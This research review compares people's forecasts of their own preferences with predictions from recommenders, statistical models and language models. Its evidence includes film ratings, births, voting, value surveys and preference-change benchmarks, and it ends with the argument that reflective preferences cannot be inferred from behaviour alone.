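- **The stacked model** combines all the recommenders' predictions with facts such as the film's age and genre. It had an extra advantage, because it learned from the ratings that other members of the study later gave.

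| Forecaster | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighborhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The members predicted their own ratings better than every recommender did. Their correlation was 0.10 higher than the stacked model's (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing which films are good and how generously they rate doesn't fully explain the members' lead. After the researchers subtracted the rating predicted by the film's and the member's past averages from each actual rating, the members' guesses still had a correlation of 0.63 with the remainder, compared with at most 0.47 for the models.

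An earlier experiment on the same site had the opposite result. In 2008, Vinod Krishnan and colleagues asked active members to predict another member's ratings from that member's profile, and collaborative filtering was more accurate on average. The studies that established that statistical prediction is superior also had people judge someone else. People seem to do much better at predicting their own tastes.

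The poor score of MovieLens's own recommender is partly due to how the site chose the films. For 445 of the 551 guesses, the film came from the hundred that the recommender had ranked highest for that member. Its predictions for those films were all fairly high and close together, which makes a strong correlation less likely. On the 60 guesses from a broader sample of films, its correlation was 0.54, still below the members' 0.84. The three models the researchers built are therefore the better test of what a recommender can do.

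The guesses also improved the models' predictions. When the researchers added a member's guess to everything the stacked model used, the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, fell by 26%. But when they started with the guess and the member's certainty and added all the machine information, the error fell so little that the improvement could have been chance.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a site could ask members a few questions once and reuse the answers. They summarized each member's earlier guesses, such as whether she usually expected to like action films more than the models predicted. The summaries did not detectably improve predictions, but the member's guess about the film in question still did. This fits Hayek's view that useful knowledge is often about particular circumstances. Members' certainty about their guesses added little, and the most certain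 members were somewhat too optimistic.

Members' lead doesn't seem to come from guesses influencing later ratings, or from members copying predictions they saw elsewhere on the site. If members were repeating a number they remembered, their lead should have faded as they forgot it. But for ratings entered at least six months after the guess, guesses still had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings, versus 0.37 for matrix factorization. The guesses matched the site's prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time, compared with the 13.1% the researchers calculated would occur by chance.

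### Where the recommenders caught up

To choose between two films, a member mainly needs to know which she will like more. Members were clearly better at predicting this than MovieLens's own recommender. Their scores were close enough to those of the other three recommenders that the differences could be due to chance. Only 77 members later gave different ratings to at least two of the films, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

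Another of the study's measures suggests that any real difference may be small. For the 47 members with at least three films, Chen and colleagues compared each rating with that member's average for the films in the study. On this measure, members' guesses had a correlation of 0.50, the stacked model 0.48 and the item-neighborhood model 0.47. Members may therefore have been better than the models mainly at predicting how high their ratings would be overall, and not much better at predicting which films they would rate higher than others.

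The recommenders also did well when they had plenty of data. In the 238 cases where members guessed about a film they had rated earlier and forgotten, the correlation was 0.67 for the guesses, 0.70 for matrix factorization and 0.73 for the item-neighborhood model. Typically, the film in these cases had about 19,000 ratings and the member had rated nearly 2,000 films. But among the third of films in the main comparison with the fewest ratings, the correlation was 0.65 for the guesses and 0.41 for matrix factorization.

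Longer delays between guess and rating also seemed to favor the models when ordering films. Among ratings entered at least 90 days after the guess, members ordered their films correctly 56% of the time, compared with 66% for matrix factorization and 73% for the item-neighborhood model. A guess may reflect someone's current mood, whereas a long record of ratings reflects more durable tastes. But this result comes from only 27 members, and their guesses still correlated more strongly with their ratings than the models' predictions did over the same period.

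The comparison uses only the 2% of guesses that led to a usable rating. People watch what they expect to like, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating. This slightly increased the members' lead, but it can only correct for differences the site recorded. MovieLens members are also enthusiasts who may know their tastes unusually well. The study didn't include a language model, which could use a film's reviews or a member's comments about what she likes.

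### Who will have a child

Births are a harder test than film ratings because they depend on years of plans, partners and luck, while watching a film takes an evening. Earlier attempts to predict people's lives had gone badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American teenagers from thousands of facts about their childhoods. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best models were only slightly better than predicting the average for everyone.

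Some researchers suspected that the samples had been too small. In 2023, a team in Denmark introduced life2vec, a model that uses population registers and treats a life somewhat like a sentence, with events such as a new job or a move in place of words. In the Dutch birth challenge, researchers could test such methods on a whole country's records.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used data from 2020 and earlier to predict which residents aged 18–45 would have a new child in 2021–2023. In the first phase, 147 people in 41 teams used a long-running survey with known outcomes for 1,382 respondents. In the second phase, a smaller group used official registers covering about 6 million people.

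The survey asked people whether they thought they would have more children and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. Predicting a birth for everyone who hoped to have a child within three years gave an F1 score of 0.62. A simple statistical model scored 0.64 by learning how often people who gave each answer went on to have a child. It learned, for example, that people who answered three years had a child much less often than people who answered one or two.

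The best survey model scored 0.76. It identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of its predictions that someone would have a child were correct. The corresponding figures for the model that used only intentions were 55% and 76%. However, only 38% of the 69 survey models scored higher than the intentions-only model, even though most of them also used intentions.

Sivak and colleagues then retrained the best model without the questions about intentions, and its score fell to 0.65. Another top model, which used every available variable, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. So the best model did much better than people's own predictions only when its data included what they said about having children. Without those answers, it still had dozens of facts about each person's life, but it predicted births only about as well as the answers to two questions did. The test group had only 395 people, so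 small differences between these scores mean little.

The best register model scored 0.59, although it learned from about 4 million people. This score can't be compared directly with 0.76, because F1 scores tend to be higher when the event is more common. Of the people in the survey test group, 22% had a child, compared with 15% of those in the registers. Many people had stopped answering the survey by 2023, and the researchers could include them only if they had reported a new child before leaving, because otherwise there was no way to tell whether a child had come later.

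Linking the survey to the registers filled in many of the missing outcomes for the people the model learned from. After the researchers retrained the best survey model on this group, it scored 0.68. When they also removed some parents from the test group, so that births were as common as in the registers, it scored 0.63, with a confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69. The remaining gap between 0.63 and 0.59 could be chance. The survey model still did better when both models were tested on the same people, with an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the register model. But it may have had a slight advantage because it had learned from members of the same survey panel.

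The intentions score of 0.64 also comes from the group in which births were more common, so it doesn't show that two questions predict births better than a national register. The survey model got much worse without those questions, which is stronger evidence that they help predict births. The registers recorded people's incomes, addresses, relatives and colleagues, but not whether they wanted a baby.

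Newer kinds of models did no better with the registers. A model similar to life2vec, trained on about 19 million life histories, scored 0.57, as did a version of Meta's Llama language model trained on written summaries of people's lives. The summaries included a prediction from a conventional model, and the team said most of Llama's performance came from that prediction. The Llama model had 8 billion parameters and dated from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of what the best language models can do now.

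To estimate the best possible score, the researchers simulated people who never changed their minds about having a child and always acted on their intentions. Only chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure could cause a wrong prediction. A model given these people's exact intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending mainly on how many births came from failed contraception. The real limit is probably lower, because real people also lose jobs, separate and change their minds, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.76 and that limit better data could close. Adding more people to the registers would probably not help much, since the best register model improved very little when it had data on more than 100,000 people.

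### Knowing what you want without knowing why

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, seem to have found a case where people predict their own preferences less accurately than a model does. They asked 50 office workers to imagine receiving pairs of emails and choose which one in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails varied in whether they were urgent, hard to answer, from someone important, or routine. After 15 choices each, the participants ranked these four factors by how much they mattered.

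On average, participants ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relationship with which emails they chose. The effort of writing a reply mattered most. The researchers then tried to predict all 750 choices with simple rules that weighted each factor.

| Rule or model | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights based on participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
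| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Best trained model | learned | learned | 60.5% |
| Weights based on participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that systems should learn from what people do rather than from what they say they want, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, yet the rule based on their rankings gave urgency a third more weight than effort. The researchers also seem to have set the best rule's weights using the same choices they tested it on, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Even so, that rule was right only 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer.

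More importantly, nobody in the study made a self-forecast. Participants explained their choices, which is a different skill from predicting them. Someone can correctly predict that she would want help with a long report to her manager but be wrong that the deadline is the reason. Participants also chose between imaginary emails on the spot, so the study can't show how well people predict what they will want later.

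Users' answers to a settings page about when they want help may mislead the system if they don't know what drives their choices. On MovieLens, the useful question was about a particular film. Similarly, an assistant would probably learn more by asking the medical student how much she expects to like each hospital than how much she cares about prestige.

### Whether people vote as they say they will

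Past behavior was clearly better than self-forecasts at predicting whether Americans would vote. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) took seven surveys, with 29,403 interviews in total, that asked people whether they would vote in a coming election, and checked the answers against official voting records.

| Election | Said they would vote and did | Said they wouldn't vote but did |
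|---|---|---|
| US general election, 2008 | 87% | 55% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 46% | 29% |
| Wisconsin recall elections, 2011 | 83% | 40% |

In all three elections, people's past voting records predicted turnout better than their own forecasts did. The forecasts were least reliable when they went against the person's habits. In 2008, 70 people who had voted in both previous general elections said they wouldn't vote, but 76% of them voted. In New Jersey, people who had voted in neither of the last two general elections often said they would vote, but only about 40% of them did.

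Some of these answers may not have been honest forecasts. Voting is respectable, so people may have told the caller they would vote when they doubted it. Rogers and Aida suggest that others may have said no to end the call or to express disgust with politics. People who sincerely meant to stay home may have changed their minds when campaigners or friends urged them to vote. These results don't show how well people would predict their own voting if they had a reason to be accurate.

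People also failed to make good use of what they knew about themselves. In Wisconsin, 80% of respondents correctly recalled whether they had voted in an election that April. Half of the respondents answered this question before predicting whether they would vote in the recall election, and the other half answered it afterwards. About 80% of each group predicted correctly, so the reminder made no difference. A statistical model would have taken their past voting into account automatically.

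A vote is also an action, and people can fail to do what they want. The student might know which hospital she prefers and still miss the deadline for ranking it. Her record of missed deadlines would help a system predict that she'll miss this one, but not which hospital she prefers.

### Moods, exercise and language models

Studies of mood and health have come close to comparing self-forecasts with models directly, but have not done so. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* found that when people expected to feel 10 points more positive than usual the next day, on a 100-point scale, they felt about 3 points more positive on average. The forecasts still helped predict mood after the researchers accounted for how people had felt on the day they made them, so they contained information that a forecast of no change would have missed. The study did not compare them with a trained model's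 predictions.

Models that predict exercise depend heavily on what people report about themselves. *Feature Selection for Physical Activity Prediction Using Ecological Momentary Assessments* (Kumar, Haag and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 people four times a day for three weeks about their mood, plans and obstacles. Its best model predicted whether someone would be active over the next four hours. Given one occasion when a person was active and one when they weren't, it would score the active one higher about 87% of the time. The most useful answers included how confident people were that they could carry out their plan and how specific the plan was. The study didn't report how well the plans alone predicted exercise, so we can't tell how much the model improved on them.

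Some behavior remains hard to predict even when people answer questions about themselves frequently. *Optimising supervised machine learning algorithms predicting cigarette cravings and lapses* reports modest accuracy for people trying to quit smoking, with large differences from person to person. The models predicted lapses better than cravings, and adding data about the individual didn't consistently help. The study didn't compare the models' predictions with the smokers' own.

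Other people can also be too optimistic about someone's plans. Chen and colleagues cite another of their 2026 studies, of an online market where people bet on whether others would achieve goals they had set themselves. The prices overstated how often people succeeded and became more accurate only late on, mostly because of the person whose goal it was.

No study has yet properly tested language models against self-forecasts. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer than most. It found that language models matched human raters at predicting health behavior, but the raters were predicting the behavior of other people described in short scenarios, and several said they needed more information about those people.

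Researchers have also built "digital twins," language models supplied with a particular person's earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that one set of twins, based on more than 500 answers per person, predicted new answers with 71.7% accuracy. That was about 88% of what people achieved by answering the same questions again, which implies that people scored about 82%. The human score measures how consistently people repeated their answers (test-retest agreement), not how well they could forecast them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the twins are better or worse than people at forecasting.

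No similar study seems to have compared people's forecasts of their own spending with a model's. Someone's past purchases might predict their grocery bill very well, as past votes predict turnout. A holiday in a country they have never visited is more like a film they haven't seen, because they have no direct experience of it.

### When each forecaster wins, and what combining them gains

The studies that measured both self-forecasts and models also tested the two combined. In the table, the middle column for births shows the best survey model without the questions about intentions, though it still used people's other answers. All the voting figures take account of age and gender. They use a different measure of explained variation from the film figures, so the two sets can't be compared.

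| What researchers predicted | Self-forecast alone | Model or past record alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, variation explained | 47% | 34% | 51% |
| Births, F1 score | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Voting in 2008, variation explained | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Voting in New Jersey, 2009 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Voting in Wisconsin, 2011 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

In every row, combining self-forecasts with models gave a better prediction than using either alone. For films, adding members' guesses made the recommenders much more accurate, but the combination beat the guesses alone by so little that the difference could be chance. For voting, most of the accuracy came from people's past record, and their own forecasts added a few percentage points at most. The birth challenge shows the largest improvement over the better of the two forecasters. People's intentions and the other facts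 about their lives were about equally useful in that challenge, and each must have correctly predicted some cases that the other missed.

Combining models that lack the same information helps less. Sivak and colleagues tried several ways of pooling the best entries in the birth challenge, and none improved on the winner. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68, which Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data*, call a slight improvement. Part of the gain came from facts the survey lacked, and part from patterns that only millions of records could reveal.

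The way someone answers a question can be informative too. Harvard Kennedy School describes two studies in which survey callers guessed whether the people they had spoken to would vote. The untrained callers' guesses improved predictions beyond respondents' own answers, because the callers picked up signs of doubt or deception in people's voices. An assistant that talks to its user might be able to do the same.

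People predict better when they are judging a specific option and know something about it, or about themselves, that the data don't contain. They do best against models that have little data, as with obscure films. Models predict better when someone has faced the same kind of decision many times, when many other people have experienced the option, or when the person has a reason to give a flattering answer. A long delay may also favor models, but the film data are too sparse to settle this.

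The medical student's decision has features of both. She has never been a resident, so there is no record of how she reacts to residencies, and she has visited the hospitals. But thousands of doctors have trained at them, and she has to predict how she will feel in three years, while most of the film ratings covered only a few months. Nobody has tested self-forecasts against models on a choice like hers. Based on these studies, the most promising approach is to ask what she expects from each hospital and then adjust her answers using what happened to earlier students who expected the same. The intentions model made this kind of adjustment for births after learning that people who hope for a child in three years follow through less often than people who hope for one next year.

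## Whether models predict change or only continuity

When little changes, a no-change forecast can look very accurate. For the University of Michigan's monthly index of US consumer confidence, repeating the previous month's figure gave a correlation of 0.967 with the actual index from July 2014 to September 2026. ConsumerSim, which uses a language model to simulate how households react to economic news, scored only slightly higher, at 0.975, according to *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*. But in the ten months when the index moved most, ConsumerSim captured 46% of the movement, the best statistical models captured at most 8%, and repeating the previous month's figure captured none.

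The difference matters because, unless it predicts a change, a system that serves people's later preferences will do the same thing as one that serves their current preferences. If a model predicts that the medical student will go on wanting what she wants now, both systems will treat her the same way. The case for acting on forecasts of later preferences therefore depends on whether a model can tell which preferences will change, and in what direction.

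### How much people change

Adults' social and political attitudes change less than their survey answers suggest. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Between 2006 and 2014 it put the same questions to the same people three times, about two years apart. If people's changes of mind last, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does, because it is more recent. If people have a settled view and sometimes stray from it, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. The researchers estimated

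expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

where α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third at all, and φ is the weight on the more recent one. If φ is 0.5, people's views are settled. The closer it is to 1, the more their changes last.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three surveys, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If none of them had changed their settled view, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence that anyone changed their mind for good.

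Even so, φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for at least three quarters of the 183 questions and scales. About 40% showed no evidence of lasting change. On most, less than 1% of people seem to have made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5%. The exceptions included gay rights, a subject of intense public debate in those years, and behavior that friends or possessions help sustain, such as going to church or owning a gun. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

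*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalyzed the same questions with a different method, treating each of the three groups of respondents separately. Settled views explained the answers better in 71% of cases, lasting change did in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

Studies that follow people for longer find lasting change on more questions, but the change is still small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys from five countries, some spanning decades, and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that people in that study moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, on average. Its own analysis of 609 questions also found that change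 was common but generally small compared with existing differences between people. For attitudes like these, it is hard to make a more accurate forecast than no change.

Everyday preferences seem to change more, at least around new experiences. In the 13-week study by Li and colleagues, several of six related preferences shifted substantially after 17.5% of planned events, but that figure depends heavily on how far a rating must move to count as a large shift.

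| Smallest move that counts, on a seven-point scale | Events after which two to five of the six preferences moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Even after a new experience, most ratings didn't move by three points. The events that met that threshold had an average of 2.6 large moves each, which comes to about 8% of all the ratings in the analysis. (The true share is somewhat higher, because this leaves out events after which only one preference, or all six, moved that far.)

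We also can't tell how many of these moves the events caused. Some must be noise, but the analysis left out events that participants had canceled or delayed, so it doesn't show how often ratings move by three points when nothing has happened. The participants were also atypical, since almost all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

### Noticing a change that has already happened

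Li and colleagues collected these ratings to help build HorizonBench, a test of whether language models can detect changes in a user's preferences. Detecting a change should be easier than forecasting one, because the record already contains the event that caused it.

The researchers used language models to write six months of conversations between an assistant and each of 360 simulated users. A typical history is about as long as a 400-page book. Some life events change two to five related preferences, at a rate based on the human data. The user mentions the event but doesn't say what she now prefers. In some histories, later conversations show her new preference.

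One simulated user owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she asks for support after a breakup and likes answers that use stories and images. During the autumn her restaurant has a fire and later wins a heritage award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model being tested has to choose the best of five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for preparing. Another describes an inspiring scene, which would have suited her in September.

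Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, choosing the correct reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores could fall that low because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the user's history, about 9% of the original set. This removed questions whose correct reply looks best even to someone who knows nothing about the user.

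All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly. That reply made up 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, compared with an expected 25%. But the excess came mainly from histories written by OpenAI's o3, for which the share was 38%. The share was close to 25% for histories written by the two other models the researchers used.

Every model was also less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, and this gap was similar in all three sets of histories. But the gap was small. The models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and only 27.9% on unchanged ones, so they had much more difficulty than change alone can explain.

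A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that models have trouble inferring a change in preferences. Li and colleagues gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
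| Relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better when the irrelevant conversations were removed, so finding the evidence wasn't the main problem. Both did better when the user stated her new preference. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only clue to that preference, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2%, about the same as guessing, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4%. But GPT-6 Astra also got half the questions wrong when the user had stated her new preference, so failing to infer preferences from life events doesn't explain all its errors.

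The test is fair only if the life events imply the new preferences. For 60 questions, the researchers showed three people the user's earlier preference and what she had said about the event, then asked each of them which of five preferences she would have afterward. The majority picked the intended one for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 70%. Their task was easier than the models', because they read one side of a single conversation and chose between preferences instead of full replies. On the 42 questions where all three were right, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra 33.3%. So at least one recent model can often infer the new preference when it is clear to people.

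Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages or rely on notes instead of rereading all of it, and both methods made the models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% on changed preferences with the full history but 40–43% with only ten selected messages. A search based on similarity tends to miss the evidence, because the relevant conversation may be about a restaurant fire when the question is about a radio debate. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 58% to 42% when it had to answer from its own notes, even though it was told to record which preferences had changed and why.

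The biggest limitation of HorizonBench is that a language model invented both the events and their effects. A high score would show that a model's predictions match other models' assumptions about how a fire or a promotion changes someone. The 60-question check shows that people make similar assumptions, but these may be as wrong as the students' forecasts about their dormitories.

### Trends in whole societies

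Changes in groups should be easier to predict than changes in individuals, because one person's passing mood tends to cancel out another's. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested whether four language models could correctly estimate how values had changed in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. The models estimated how each population would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey, and the researchers used these estimates to place each country on a map with two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance, participation and self-expression.

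When the researchers named a country without a year, the models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. Their average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the center. But their answers were often out of date. The survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 years (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 7 years (Claude Opus 4.8) older than the country's most recent one.

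When the researchers also named years, the models got the direction of change roughly right for most countries. That isn't very impressive, because nearly all the countries had moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by applying that shift to every country. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's changes between periods, comparing, for example, its change for 2005–2012 with the country's actual change in 2012–2017. Shuffling should worsen the match if a model's answers reflect when each country changed. It clearly worsened the match for Gemini, barely worsened it for Claude, and made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

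The models also underestimated how much countries' values had changed. In ten countries, values had changed steadily in one direction, and the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. In six others, including Japan, India and Indonesia, values had moved one way and then turned back. Across four models and six countries, the models reproduced this reversal in only four of 24 cases, where a reversal had to be a sharp turn at the right time with at least half the real movement.

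These answers described the past, which the models' training text presumably covered, so predicting future change should be even harder.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained models specifically to follow changes in values. They divided World Values Survey respondents into 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States, such as American women aged 45–59 with higher education and medium incomes. The models learned to predict a group's most common answer to a question from its most common answer in the previous survey, about five years earlier. An enhanced version also used major events between the two surveys, such as those recorded by the Pew Research Center. The largest improvements over a model without this training were 31% on questions used in training and 34% on new ones.

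A harder test would compare the trained model with a forecast that repeats the group's previous answer, which the model had in its instructions. The most common answer is also a crude measure of change. If the share of a group choosing an option falls from 80% to 55%, that option is still the most common answer, and a forecast of no change counts as correct.

Testing a model's forecasts requires surveys taken after its training text ended. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o the share of Americans who had told the General Social Survey that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all," which rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, predicted 69% for 2024, with a likely range of 66–72%. The actual figure was 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have missed by about 7 points, half the model's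 error.

Acceptance fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and in every age group. Some of the fall may be because the survey had been moving from face-to-face interviews to the web, where people may answer sensitive questions differently. But GPT-4o was overconfident more generally. Across 17 attitudes, its 80% ranges contained the 2024 figure only 59% of the time.

GPT-3.5, an older model, did better over a longer period. Ghenis gave it data up to 2010 and asked it to predict 16 attitudes in 2024. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figures. Its training text ran to September 2021, so that text may have covered most of the period. The model can't simply have reproduced survey results from the text, though, because it predicted that 46% would support abortion for any reason, when the survey had already found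 50% in 2018.

GPT-3.5 correctly predicted the direction of 14 of the 15 attitudes that moved. Since 13 of the 15 moved in a liberal direction, someone who always predicted a liberal shift would have done almost as well. GPT-3.5 did predict that trust in other people would fall, but by 2 points, when the actual drop was 8. Like the models in the World Values Survey study, it tended to predict too little change.

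### Which people will change

The consumer-confidence panel, which surveyed 1,034 US adults three times between September and November 2026, tests predictions about groups and individuals on the same data. The no-change forecast was a strong baseline, because 68–85% of people, depending on the question, gave exactly the same answer four weeks later. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose a more flattering one after seeing the results.

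Between the second and third surveys, Democrats won control of Congress and share prices fell. Over the full eight weeks, the gap in confidence between Democrats and Republicans shifted by 11.2 points, and stockholders' confidence fell by 5.2 points relative to that of people without stocks. ConsumerSim correctly predicted the direction of such shifts in 13 of 14 comparisons between groups. Across all 14, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual shifts, or 0.77 without the three comparisons based on party.

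ConsumerSim was much worse at predicting which individuals would change. After adjusting for each person's initial confidence, the correlation between predicted and actual change was only 0.089. This was better than chance, since the real predictions beat 999 of the 1,000 placebo runs, and ConsumerSim's errors were smaller than those of the no-change forecast. But the predictions explained less than 1% of the remaining variation in people's changes (0.089² is about 0.008).

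To find out how much of that variation anyone could have predicted, the researchers trained statistical models on the outcomes. With the same demographic and economic facts that ConsumerSim had, the correlation was 0.034. Adding people's psychological traits and financial vulnerability raised it to 0.168, which still accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Other data might reveal more, so this isn't an upper limit, but some of the variation must be noise.

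Before each survey, ConsumerSim also received the latest news and economic figures, which a true forecaster wouldn't have. It was therefore predicting how people would react to known events, including, for the third survey, the election result. In the quiet four weeks before the second survey, its predictions had essentially no correlation with individuals' changes (0.005). Over the eight weeks, the correlation was 0.11 for people who followed economic news at least once a week, but the predictions were close to useless for those who followed it less often.

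A model that correctly predicts that Democrats will become more confident after winning an election may still be unable to predict which Democrats will. An assistant serving one person has the same problem. It might correctly predict that doctors come to care more about time at home during residency and still be wrong about the student it serves.

This problem predates the wide use of language models. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 studies that had followed couples over time. It used machine learning to identify which questionnaire answers best predicted how good a relationship was. But no combination of answers predicted well whether the relationship would get better or worse during the study.

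Even the success at predicting relationship quality may be less impressive than it seems. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general factor accounts for most of the variation in 34 common relationship measures. People who are happy with their partner apparently tend to give favorable answers on all of them, so predicting one measure from another is partly predicting that happiness from itself.

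Simulating individuals with a language model can also create changes that never happened. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. The real people switched sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Simulated respondents built on a Qwen model with existing methods did so in 14.9–18.1% of cases, although nothing had happened to them between answers. With the paper's own method, the rate was 7.4% on Qwen but only 0.4% on another model, Gemma. A forecast based on simulated people could therefore show too much change or too little, depending on the model.

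None of these studies compared a model's predictions of change with people's own. The data from Li and colleagues' 13-week study would allow this. At each survey, the 160 participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowds, and predicted their ratings for every later survey, up to 12 weeks ahead. They also predicted how they would later rate preferences linked to events they had planned. The researchers have released these forecasts, along with participants' explanations of why some were wrong, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with a model's forecasts.

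Researchers could run the comparison by giving a model a participant's earlier ratings and a description of the planned event, then scoring the model, the participant and a no-change forecast on the same later ratings. If participants showed projection bias, they would predict smaller changes in their ratings than actually occurred. A model could then do better by predicting larger changes, provided it got the direction right. Because most ratings change little, the researchers would also need to score the large changes separately.

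## Whether predictions of reflective preferences can be checked

Researchers can check a forecast of someone's later preference by waiting and then asking. In three years, the medical student can say whether she would choose the same hospital again. Her reflective preference is harder to check, because she may never get the information or do the careful thinking it depends on. If a model predicts that she would choose psychiatry on reflection, and she happily becomes a surgeon, the prediction could still be right.

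### Opposite wants, identical behavior

Watching her for longer wouldn't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to how much she wants each outcome. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and it includes all her biases. An observer sees only what she does, which is p(R). Suppose the student ranks a hospital in Boston above one in her home town. Two descriptions fit:

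- She values Boston at 1 and home at 0, and picks what she values most.
- She values Boston at −1 and home at 0, and picks what she values least.

The same trick works for any behavior. If we reverse all the wants in a description of her and also reverse the way she pursues them, the new description predicts the same choices for the rest of her life, so we could not use a forecasting contest to tell the two apart. A third description, in which she wants nothing and ranks Boston first out of fixed habit, also fits. Any set of wants fits her behavior if we pair it with a suitable account of how she acts on them.

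Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so more data on her behavior can't help show what she wants. A model could predict every one of her later choices and still infer the opposite of what she wants. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior, and she could be mistaken about herself.

Nobody would believe that she picks what she wants least. Scientists usually rule out such explanations by preferring simpler ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether that would work here. They measured the simplicity of each description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Describing her as picking what she wants least adds little more than two minus signs to the program, and the description in which she wants nothing is among the simplest.

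They also argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic description would be longer because it would have to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic description would have to include that difference and how much the effect varies from person to person.

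Yet people judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions, and no one can derive them from observation alone. An AI would need such assumptions too. If they were good, it might estimate the student's reflective preference correctly, but its record of predicting her behavior wouldn't show whether they were good.

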